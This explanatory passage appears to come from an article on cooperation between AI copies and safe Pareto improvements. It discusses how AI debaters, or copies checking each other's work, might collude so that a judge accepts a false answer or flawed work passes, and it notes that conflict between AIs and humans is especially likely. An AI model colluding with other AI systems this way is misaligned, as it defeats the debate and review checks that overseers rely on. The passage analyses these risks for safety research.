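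DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks the AIs or their developers might rule these out by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI from changing its goals without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal.

### When cooperation harms others

Cooperation that benefits the copies may harm everyone else. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that people usually want firms to compete on price, so cooperation between their pricing programs would be a problem. They add that some safety proposals, including debate, depend on AI systems competing with each other. Two debaters that care only about winning gain nothing by colluding, but they might cooperate if both also want something outside the debate, such as for the judge to accept a false answer. A developer who uses one copy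 to check another's work has the same problem if both copies want flawed work to pass.

The assumptions that help copies cooperate may also fail between AIs and people. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely in conflicts between AIs and humans. People find it hard to measure what an AI can do or to interpret how it works, and sudden increases in its abilities could undermine any bargain. Copies that can verify each other's promises might therefore reach agreements that they could not reach with humans.

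A safe Pareto improvement is safe only for the players whose payoffs are in the table. In the example of Aliceland and Bobbesia, the desert between the two countries is sparsely populated, but the game doesn't include payoffs for the people who live there.
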